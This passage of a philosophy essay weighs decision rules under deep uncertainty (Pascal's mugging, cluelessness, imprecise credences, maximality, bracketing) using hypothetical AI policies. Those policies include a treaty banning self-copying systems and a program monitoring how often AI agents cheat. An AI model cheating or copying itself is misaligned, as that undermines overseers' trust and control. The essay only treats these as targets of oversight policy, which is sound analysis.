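Tarsney's thresholds come from a single guess for each input, which he thinks is the wrong way to handle uncertainty. Over long periods, most of an effect's chance of surviving comes from the possibility that nullifying events are rare. Suppose the rate of these events is equally likely to be one in 1,000 years or one in a million years. The average rate is about one in 2,000 years, which would give an effect less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the true chance is about 49.5%, because the effect would almost certainly last that long if the lower rate is right.

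A small chance of a very stable future can decide the comparison. Tarsney assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle the stars if it survives, and a further 1 in 1,000 chance that nullifying events will then happen no more than once in a million years. These odds make the pandemic research at least 47 times as valuable as public health, but the chance that the $1 million makes a difference in such a future is 2 in 10^20. If there is also a one in a million chance that each star could support 10^25 happy lives at once, the research becomes about 160 billion times as valuable, while the chance that it makes a difference in that future falls to 2 in 10^26.

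An argument from a selection forecast could end up in the same position. The act it recommends would succeed only if the forecast is right, the act changes how selection operates, and the change lasts. However low an opponent puts these probabilities, an advocate can answer by assuming a larger future.

One reason to ignore such probabilities is that taking them into account leaves people open to what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people by magic. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Karnofsky adds that if donors reasoned this way, charities would have no incentive to disclose details that might lower their estimates, and nobody could justify an expensive investigation of a project that seemed outstanding.

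A more practical objection is that tiny probabilities are hard to measure. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) discusses a journalist who doubted that anyone could tell whether a charity cuts the odds of doom by one in 10^17 or by a vastly smaller amount, even though the two figures lead to opposite decisions. The post agrees that arguments from such probabilities are very shaky, but replies that people worried about AI risk seldom use them.

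One argument against a cutoff is that its result depends on how people divide up a risk. A large asteroid has about a 1 in 600,000 chance of hitting Earth in any year, or about 1 in 6,000 over a century. A government that ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 would ignore the asteroid when planning for one year but prepare for it when planning for a century. Defenders of expected value also argue from a series of trades. Suppose a person accepts a 1% cut in the chance of winning whenever the prize grows a thousandfold. After 2,000 such trades the chance is about 2 in a billion, so anyone who rejects the final gamble has to explain which trade was the mistake.

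Tarsney proposes an alternative without a fixed cutoff. Roughly, a person may ignore tiny probabilities in some choices, but in fewer of them when they are more uncertain about the value of everything the choice doesn't affect. He finds that choices like the one between public health and pandemic research are borderline. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* discusses a related intuition, that people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning, even if their adjusted probabilities are the same.

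Nobody has a rule that avoids all these problems. Wilkinson (2023) argues in *How to neglect the long term* that critics face a similar difficulty if they reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, regardless of what people can do for future generations. Critics have an easier task if they dispute the estimates.

### Thorstad on long-run estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common estimates of the value of preventing extinction are too high by many orders of magnitude. One mistake is to treat a small cut in the total risk over all time as a small achievement. Bostrom estimated that Earth could support 10^16 more lives over a billion years, so that cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk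 in each century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

Another mistake is to ignore the other dangers that would remain. In one of its models, an earlier study estimated that spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% would cost between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, which raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programs. A high overall risk of extinction therefore makes reducing any one danger less valuable, unless the overall risk will soon fall and stay low.

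Thorstad's remaining criticism is that these estimates count how many people the universe could hold rather than how many are likely to be born. Demographers project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, there will be no more than 20 to 30 billion future births. Some people respond with another selection forecast, that groups with large families will become more common and reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling even in the groups with the most children, and that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size. In terms of the Price equation, he expects the transmission term to outweigh the selection term. The best evidence against his view is the Amish, most of whose children stay Amish.

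A similar disagreement affects Tarsney's threshold. Thorstad assumes that each colony would develop for about a thousand years before its people wanted to move on to the next star, about five light years away. Settlement would then spread at 0.5% of light speed rather than 10%, and the research would beat public health only if nullifying events happened less often than once in about 69,000 years.

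Hanson's argument implies that the leading settlers would not wait. At a third of light speed, as in the earlier example, they would reach about 37 times as many stars by any given date as they would at Tarsney's speed. But if they spent nearly all their resources on expansion, each star might hold far less of what people value. If each held a thirty-seventh as much, the extra speed would add no value. Selection could therefore raise the model's speed input while lowering its value per star, and an assessor who changed only the speed would then overstate the result.

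*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* disputes Thorstad's conclusions and cites an estimate of 10^52 future people. With a number that large, a correction of a few orders of magnitude makes little difference, as long as there is a reasonable chance that extinction risk will eventually fall close to zero. Thorstad also argues that if earlier estimates missed at least three important factors, there are probably others that nobody has modeled, and nobody knows whether they would raise or lower the estimates.

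### What a low weight means in practice

A forecast is worth acting on if its probability of being right is above the break-even point for some available option. If an act gains G when the forecast is right and loses L when it is wrong, the break-even probability is L / (G + L). A 5% chance of being right doesn't mean spending 5% of a budget on the forecast.

The treaty's break-even point is 30%, as before. Suppose a licensing rule with an expiry date gains 2 if the forecast is right and loses 0.2 if it is wrong, while a program to monitor how often AI agents cheat gains 0.5 or loses 0.01. The rule then breaks even at about 9% and the monitoring at about 2%. A person who gives the forecast a 14% chance of being right should support both the rule and the monitoring but reject the treaty. At 5%, only the monitoring is worthwhile. At 1%, none of the options is, so giving the forecast that weight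 has the same effect as ignoring it, at least until someone proposes an option with a lower break-even point or finds better evidence. The weight also makes no difference if the forecast recommends something the person would do anyway, such as trying to avoid a nuclear war.

Karnofsky's rule of thumb is to require more evidence the more an argument asks people to do. The break-even formula is consistent with this when the possible gains are of ordinary size. But when the possible gain is 10^13 lives and the possible loss is one life, the break-even probability is one in 10^13, and someone who can't tell whether the right probability is one in 10^12 or one in 10^14 can't tell whether it is above or below break-even.

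## Deciding when no probability can be defended

Someone in that position may suspect that there is no right probability. Tarsney's model and Karnofsky's shrinkage both start from definite probabilities, which anyone can supply by guessing. But if two careful people can defend guesses on opposite sides of the break-even point, each person's result does little more than reflect their own guess.

### Unknown effects that cancel

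In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He argued that consequences can't guide our actions because we can't foresee most of them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his reasoning. Acts that affect which people come into existence usually have vast effects that nobody can trace. Many important acts are of this kind, and a very large number of trivial acts help cause such acts. The effects a person can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.

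*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates the problem with a story from a priest named Max Tremmel. Tremmel's predecessor, Johann Kühberger, said that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), agrees that distant effects don't fade away. Someone who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can be enough to change which child a couple conceives. That child's whole life is then a consequence of the decision to help. The effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If an act has a million later effects, each independently and equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, the total will be about 800 units from zero on average.

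The person deciding whether to help the old woman has no idea whether the total effect will be good or bad. For any story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. Greaves concludes that the two stories deserve equal probabilities, so they cancel in the expected value even though they won't cancel in fact. The foreseeable benefit to the old woman then settles the choice. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

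The argument relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle gives contradictory answers when applied carelessly. Suppose someone will take a plain-covered book from a shelf. Treating "red" and "not red" alike gives red a probability of one half, but treating ten possible colors alike gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that this counts only against an unrestricted version of the principle, and that the statistics behind medical trials rely on similar assumptions. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that we can't defend the principle independently but can't make practical decisions without it.

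### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves is more worried about complex cluelessness, where a person has some reasons to think one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better than another's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

Greaves's main example is a charity that hands out insecticide-treated nets to protect children from malaria. Saving children may enlarge the population, or shrink it if parents who expect their children to survive have fewer. A larger population may damage the environment or produce more inventions. These arguments draw on different evidence, so they aren't mirror images like the two stories about the dictator. Greaves adds that no plausible principle gives a claim a 50% chance just because the arguments about it are inconclusive. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex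 cases fails and that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes.

If the distinction holds, forecasts of far-future selection involve both kinds of cluelessness. A treaty that bans self-copying systems will change who meets whom, and so who eventually commands the first starships, but nobody has any reason to expect better or worse captains. There are reasons, however, to expect either of two effects on competition. The treaty might prevent a harmful competition, or it might restrain only the careful and let everyone else shape the future. Hendrycks expects something like the second outcome among companies. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether inspectors could catch cheats and how quickly rivals could overtake the signatories.

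The treaty's gain of 7 assumed that it would work if the forecast is right. Suppose instead that, if the forecast is right, the treaty is equally likely to restrain everybody, which gains 7, or only the careful, which loses 7. Its expected gain is then zero if the forecast is right, and it still loses 3 if the forecast is wrong, so its expected value is negative unless the forecast is certain to be right. An assessor therefore has to estimate how likely the act is to work as well as how likely the forecast is to be right, and the first estimate may be just as hard to defend.

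### A range instead of a number

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief given as a range of probabilities because the evidence does not fix one number. The simpler treaty gains 7 if the forecast is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, so if the probability that the forecast is right is p, the treaty is worth 10p − 3. If an assessor can defend only that p lies between 10% and 60%, the treaty's value lies between −2 and +3, which leaves open whether to adopt it.

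Other verdicts hold across the whole range of probabilities. Suppose that a larger monitoring program than the one considered earlier costs 0.05 whatever happens and gains 1 if the forecast is right. Its value is p − 0.05, which runs from 0.05 to 0.55 as p runs from 0.1 to 0.6. Because the value is always positive, the assessor can support the program without settling on a probability.

An open verdict is different from a tie. If signing the treaty were exactly as good as doing nothing, improving the treaty by 0.1 would make signing better. Here, the improved treaty would be worth between −1.9 and +3.1, so the verdict would still be open. Greaves thinks this may help explain why cluelessness is so uncomfortable, since people don't mind picking at random between equally good options.

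Greaves also considers the sceptical response that a rational person should settle on one probability anyway and maximize expected value. Mogensen calls this response naive because he thinks a precise number hides how little we know. Lewis (2023) presents both judgments in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. A middle course is to keep a single number but admit that it is fragile, meaning that new evidence could easily change it. The choice matters in practice because someone with a fragile 35% should still sign the treaty, unless waiting for evidence is better, while someone with a range of probabilities has no such guidance.

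Using a range still involves guesswork. Mogensen concedes that he cannot prove a rational person's range must be wide, and that his argument rests largely on intuition. Someone also has to choose where the range ends. If the assessor lowered the bottom of the range from 10% to 4%, monitoring would lose 0.01 at that end, and the range would not settle whether to monitor either.

### Rules for choosing with a range

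Maximality, the rule that Mogensen considers most carefully, forbids an option only if some other option does better at every probability in the range. It permits either signing the treaty or doing nothing. If monitoring is also available, maximality forbids doing nothing, because monitoring is better at every probability in the range.

The main argument for maximality is that it doesn't impose a preference where the evidence supports none. Its main drawback is that it permits too much. Suppose a government could also sign a half-strength treaty that gains 3.5 or loses 1.5, but costs an extra 0.1 to run. If p is below 32%, doing nothing is better than the half-strength treaty, and if p is above 28%, the full treaty is better. So the half-strength treaty is never the best choice. Maximality still permits it, because neither alternative is better at every probability.

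The philosopher Adam Elga devised a problem that raises a different difficulty. Suppose the probability that a claim is true lies between 10% and 80%. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in the range, so maximality may allow a person to turn down both, one after the other, and miss the $5.

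Mogensen cites 2018 estimates that the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a sick child, while giving out bed nets saves a young child's life for about $4,500. He argues that if the long-run effects of both donations matter most and nobody can estimate them, maximality permits giving to either charity. He suspects that the same goes for work aimed at the far future, because there is so little evidence that it succeeds. He claims only that nobody can rule out maximality. He is inclined to believe the conventional rankings of charities, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

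Greaves considers a much stricter rule, which permits an option only if no alternative does better at any probability in the range. This rule would forbid both signing the treaty and doing nothing, leaving no permissible choice. Greaves finds more promising the view that there is no fact about which of the two is permissible, but this view only describes the discomfort of choosing between them.

A more decisive rule is to choose the option whose worst expected value across the range of probabilities is highest. The worst values are −2 for the treaty, 0 for doing nothing and 0.05 for monitoring, so the rule favors monitoring. A person who follows it and thinks ahead will also take both of Elga's bets. Mogensen objects that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. If the range reached down to zero, the treaty's worst case would be −3 however much good it might do.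 The rule can also require people to pay to avoid free information.

The worst-case rule doesn't always favor rejecting the treaty, though. So far, the calculation has measured everything against doing nothing, which leaves out the harm that the forecast predicts. Suppose that harm is a loss of 10 if nobody acts. Doing nothing then has an expected value of −10p, which falls to −6 at the top of the range. The treaty leaves a loss of 3 whether the forecast is right (−10 + 7) or wrong, so its worst case is only −3, and the rule now requires it. Anyone who cites the worst case for or against an act should therefore say what they expect to happen without it.

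In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that both maximality and the worst-case rule let a few extreme probabilities outweigh all the others. They examine robust satisficing, which favors the option that does acceptably well over the widest range of probabilities or scenarios. Policy analysts at RAND, an American research organization, developed computer tools for this kind of planning. Robalino and Lempert (2000) compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mixture of the two across 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions. The mixture did better than taxes alone unless there was little chance of severe climate damage or of the economy departing from textbook assumptions.

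Mogensen and Thorstad defend the rule by comparing it to approval voting. They treat each probability in the range as a voter who approves every option whose expected value reaches a fixed threshold, and the option with the most approvals wins. If 60% of voters prefer a mixed climate policy and 40% prefer a tax, the mixture wins an ordinary election. But if two versions of the mixture run and split its supporters evenly, the tax wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids this splitting of votes between similar options because most people who approve of one version will also approve of the other.

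Which option is preferred depends on the threshold. If an option only has to be no worse than doing nothing, monitoring passes across the whole range of probabilities, while the treaty passes only from 30% to 60%, which is three fifths of the range. If an option has to be worth at least 1, the treaty passes on two fifths of the range and monitoring on none of it, so the treaty is preferred.

Counting shares of the range also seems to treat every probability in it as equally likely. Their average is 35%, and a person who accepted that figure would be using a single probability again. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the range need not contain one true probability, so the shares need not be probabilities either, though they aren't sure readers will be persuaded. They think the objection is harder to answer when analysts count possible futures, because exactly one future will happen. They also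 point out that nobody has yet observed the long-run results of decisions made with RAND's methods.

### Bracketing

Most people would say that giving bed nets is better than granting wishes because we know nets save children, and that we should ignore effects nobody can assess. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into a theory.

In their illustration, a donation for nets is worth 10 to one child and a donation for a wish is worth 1 to another. Future people lose 100 if natural resources run out and gain 50 otherwise. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets. The total expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for nets. Bracketing sets the future people aside because nobody can say which donation is better for them. It then favors nets, because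 they are worth 10 to the first child and the wish is worth only 1 to the second.

Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of bracketing. The bottom-up version leaves out each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, and this can favor an option that is worse overall. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and gives 10 to either Ben or Cara, while option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara gets nothing under A. Nobody knows which of them that is. B is certain to provide more in total, 20 units against 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Cara individually, so the bottom-up version leaves them both out and favors A. The top-down version, which Kollin and colleagues prefer, uses the largest groups for which it is clear which option is better. Here that group is all three people, so it favors B.

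For the treaty, suppose that people alive today certainly lose 0.5 because they can't use the banned systems, and that the effect on future people runs from −1.5 to +3.5. The total still runs from −2 to +3. Top-down bracketing sets aside the effect on future people and rejects the treaty because of the loss today. It accepts monitoring without setting anyone aside, because the total is positive across the whole range. But this verdict depends on the information being helpful. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post that introduces the theory, notes that bracketing can remove the value of information. If the results might lead to either a useful ban or a harmful one, the sign of the effect on future people could be indeterminate, and bracketing would then count only the 0.05 loss from monitoring.

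Bracketing can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. A trader could then charge someone with these rankings a fee for each swap until they held their original option again and had less money. Kollin and colleagues propose a version of bracketing for sequences of choices, which they argue avoids this problem.

The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a deeper objection. When the verdict for future people is open, their interests aren't tied, so a small benefit to somebody else shouldn't settle the question as it would break a tie. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes the way of weighing reasons that they dispute. The reply is fair, but the objection still seems strong when the stakes are uneven. If the treaty's effect on future people ran from −1.5 million to +3.5 million, the loss of 0.5 today would still decide against it.

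*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (Di Giovanni 2025) extends the idea to people who are unsure which moral theory is right. If one theory they take seriously makes every pair of options incomparable, averaging across theories does too. Di Giovanni proposes bracketing out that theory and letting the theories that can compare the options guide the choice.

### Possibilities that nobody has considered

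All these rules assume that the assessor has thought of the possibilities that matter. Failing to do so is called unawareness, and Kollin, Di Giovanni and colleagues treat it as an important reason for using ranges of probabilities. Assessors who know their list is incomplete have to include a catch-all, "something not on the list". Any precise probability for the catch-all would be arbitrary, and so would any estimate of how good or bad it would be.

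Suppose an assessor thinks the treaty is worth 0.5 if one of the listed possibilities determines its effects, but there is a 20% chance that something unlisted will. If its value in that case could be anywhere from −10 to +10, its overall value lies between −1.6 and +2.4. The assessor can then no longer give a single probability or a favorable verdict.

Hanson's forecast already changed in a similar way when the 2008 chapter added colonists who stay put. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness* argues that even Mogensen understates our ignorance, because he leaves out considerations that nobody has discovered yet and things that aliens might do if humanity didn't do them. A treaty that slowed human expansion, for example, might leave more space for a civilization whose values we can't guess.

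Unawareness gives no special reason for doing nothing, since inaction also has effects that planners haven't listed. Planners can reduce their unawareness a little. With RAND's methods, analysts search large numbers of simulated futures for ones where a plan fails, and ask participants to suggest new options. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the idea that options that do well across known scenarios are also more likely to avoid disaster in unknown ones, but they aren't sure they would endorse it.

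### Excluding the forecast altogether

Full exclusion means that the forecast has no influence on the decision, even as a small probability. It is stricter than maximality, under which the forecast can make the treaty permissible, and bracketing, which uses the forecast wherever it gives a clear verdict.

The best case for exclusion rests on two arguments. First, if we can't tell whether restraint would make the far future better or worse, we may have no more reason to expect one than the other, so it seems natural to count the effect as zero. Second, clear benefits to people alive now shouldn't lose out to effects that nobody can assess.

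Perhaps the best argument against using these probabilities is that people's motives can shape their guesses. With a range from 10% to 60%, a supporter of the treaty can sincerely choose 40% and calculate that the treaty is worth 1, while an opponent can sincerely choose 20% and calculate that it loses 1. No result will ever discredit either guess. Courts exclude some evidence that might be true because juries tend to misuse it, and a government might exclude far-future probabilities for the same reason.

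Some sceptics add that selection may have biased us towards optimism. People who believed in humanity's future may have had more children, or tried harder to survive, than people who didn't. We might then believe that a long future would be good because that belief helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it is true.

The reply is that one could tell a similar evolutionary story about almost any belief. Pessimists may have noticed dangers sooner, and people who never thought about the far future may have saved their energy for their families. Showing that selection produced the optimism would require evidence that it is heritable and that it raised our ancestors' fitness. Many people also feel that there is no moral reason to create extra happy lives, which would be surprising if selection had strongly favored the opposite view. Evolution more plausibly gave people a desire for sex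 and a wish to care for their children than opinions about distant generations. Defenders of the argument answer that it needs only some bias, but then its force depends on how strong the bias was, which nobody has estimated. Even if the argument works, it is a reason to doubt that the future will be good, but hardly a reason to ignore the pessimistic forecasts, such as Hendrycks's.

Critics of exclusion can start by challenging the appeal to symmetry. The treaty's expected gains and losses cancel exactly only if the forecast has a 30% chance of being right, while monitoring's cancel exactly only if the chance is 5%. The chance can't be both, so a person who counts both effects as zero is doing more than declining to guess. Jay (2020, *Subjective Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable*) also argues that consequentialists can't solve their problem by being indifferent to unforeseeable consequences.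 Excluding a forecast is a decision about how to treat evidence, and it needs a justification.

Weak evidence can still be informative. *Clues for consequentialists* argues, in reply to Lenman, that we can have good statistical grounds for thinking that certain patterns of action tend to turn out better, even when we can't trace the effects of any single act. The evidence about selection, such as the beetle experiment, similarly gives us some information despite being weak.

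Exclusion is also hard to confine to the far future. Greaves points out that decisions about going to war, having children or choosing a degree involve strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people decide anyway, and few would advise a government to ignore every disputed consequence of a war.

The most serious problem with exclusion is that, in the monitoring example, someone who thinks the forecast has at least a 10% chance of being right but still excludes it would turn down a program that is worth having at every probability they consider possible. Exclusion is therefore easier to defend as a rule for institutions, which may need protection from convenient guesses about costly acts, than as an account of what a careful individual has reason to do.

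### What each rule permits

The decision rules disagree less about some kinds of action than others. The table compares four actions with doing nothing, using the 10% to 60% range. The first is testing AI agents before release, which is worth 0.2 to present customers whether or not the forecast is right. The licensing rule from the earlier example gains 2 or loses 0.2. The threshold for robust satisficing is being no worse than doing nothing, and it also rejects any option that another beats at every probability.

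| Action | Value across the range | Maximality | Worst case | Robust satisficing | Top-down bracketing | Full exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agents to protect present customers | 0.2 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Monitoring | 0.05 to 0.55 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Rejected |
| Licensing rule with an expiry date | 0.02 to 1.12 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Rejected |
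| Treaty that is hard to reverse | −2 to +3 | Optional | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The treaty's row is the least secure. The worst-case rule would require the treaty if doing nothing risked a loss of 10, and robust satisficing would select it if the threshold were high enough. Someone who wants to defend a costly, irreversible act without a precise probability therefore has to argue that inaction is dangerous, not just that the forecast might be right.

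The first row looks secure only because it leaves out the long-run side effects of testing. If those could be anywhere from −1 to +1, testing would be worth between −0.8 and 1.2, and maximality would make it optional, as it does with malaria nets. Bracketing and full exclusion would still require testing. This is the strongest practical argument for them, since most people are more confident that we should prevent obvious harm now than in any rule for handling ranges.

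The case for monitoring and the licensing rule depends on the bottom of the probability range. If it were 4%, maximality would make both optional, and the worst-case rule would reject them. An advocate could argue that the forecast should be given a probability of at least 10%, but reducing the program's cost may be easier. If monitoring cost 0.01 instead of 0.05, it would be worth having at any probability above 1%.
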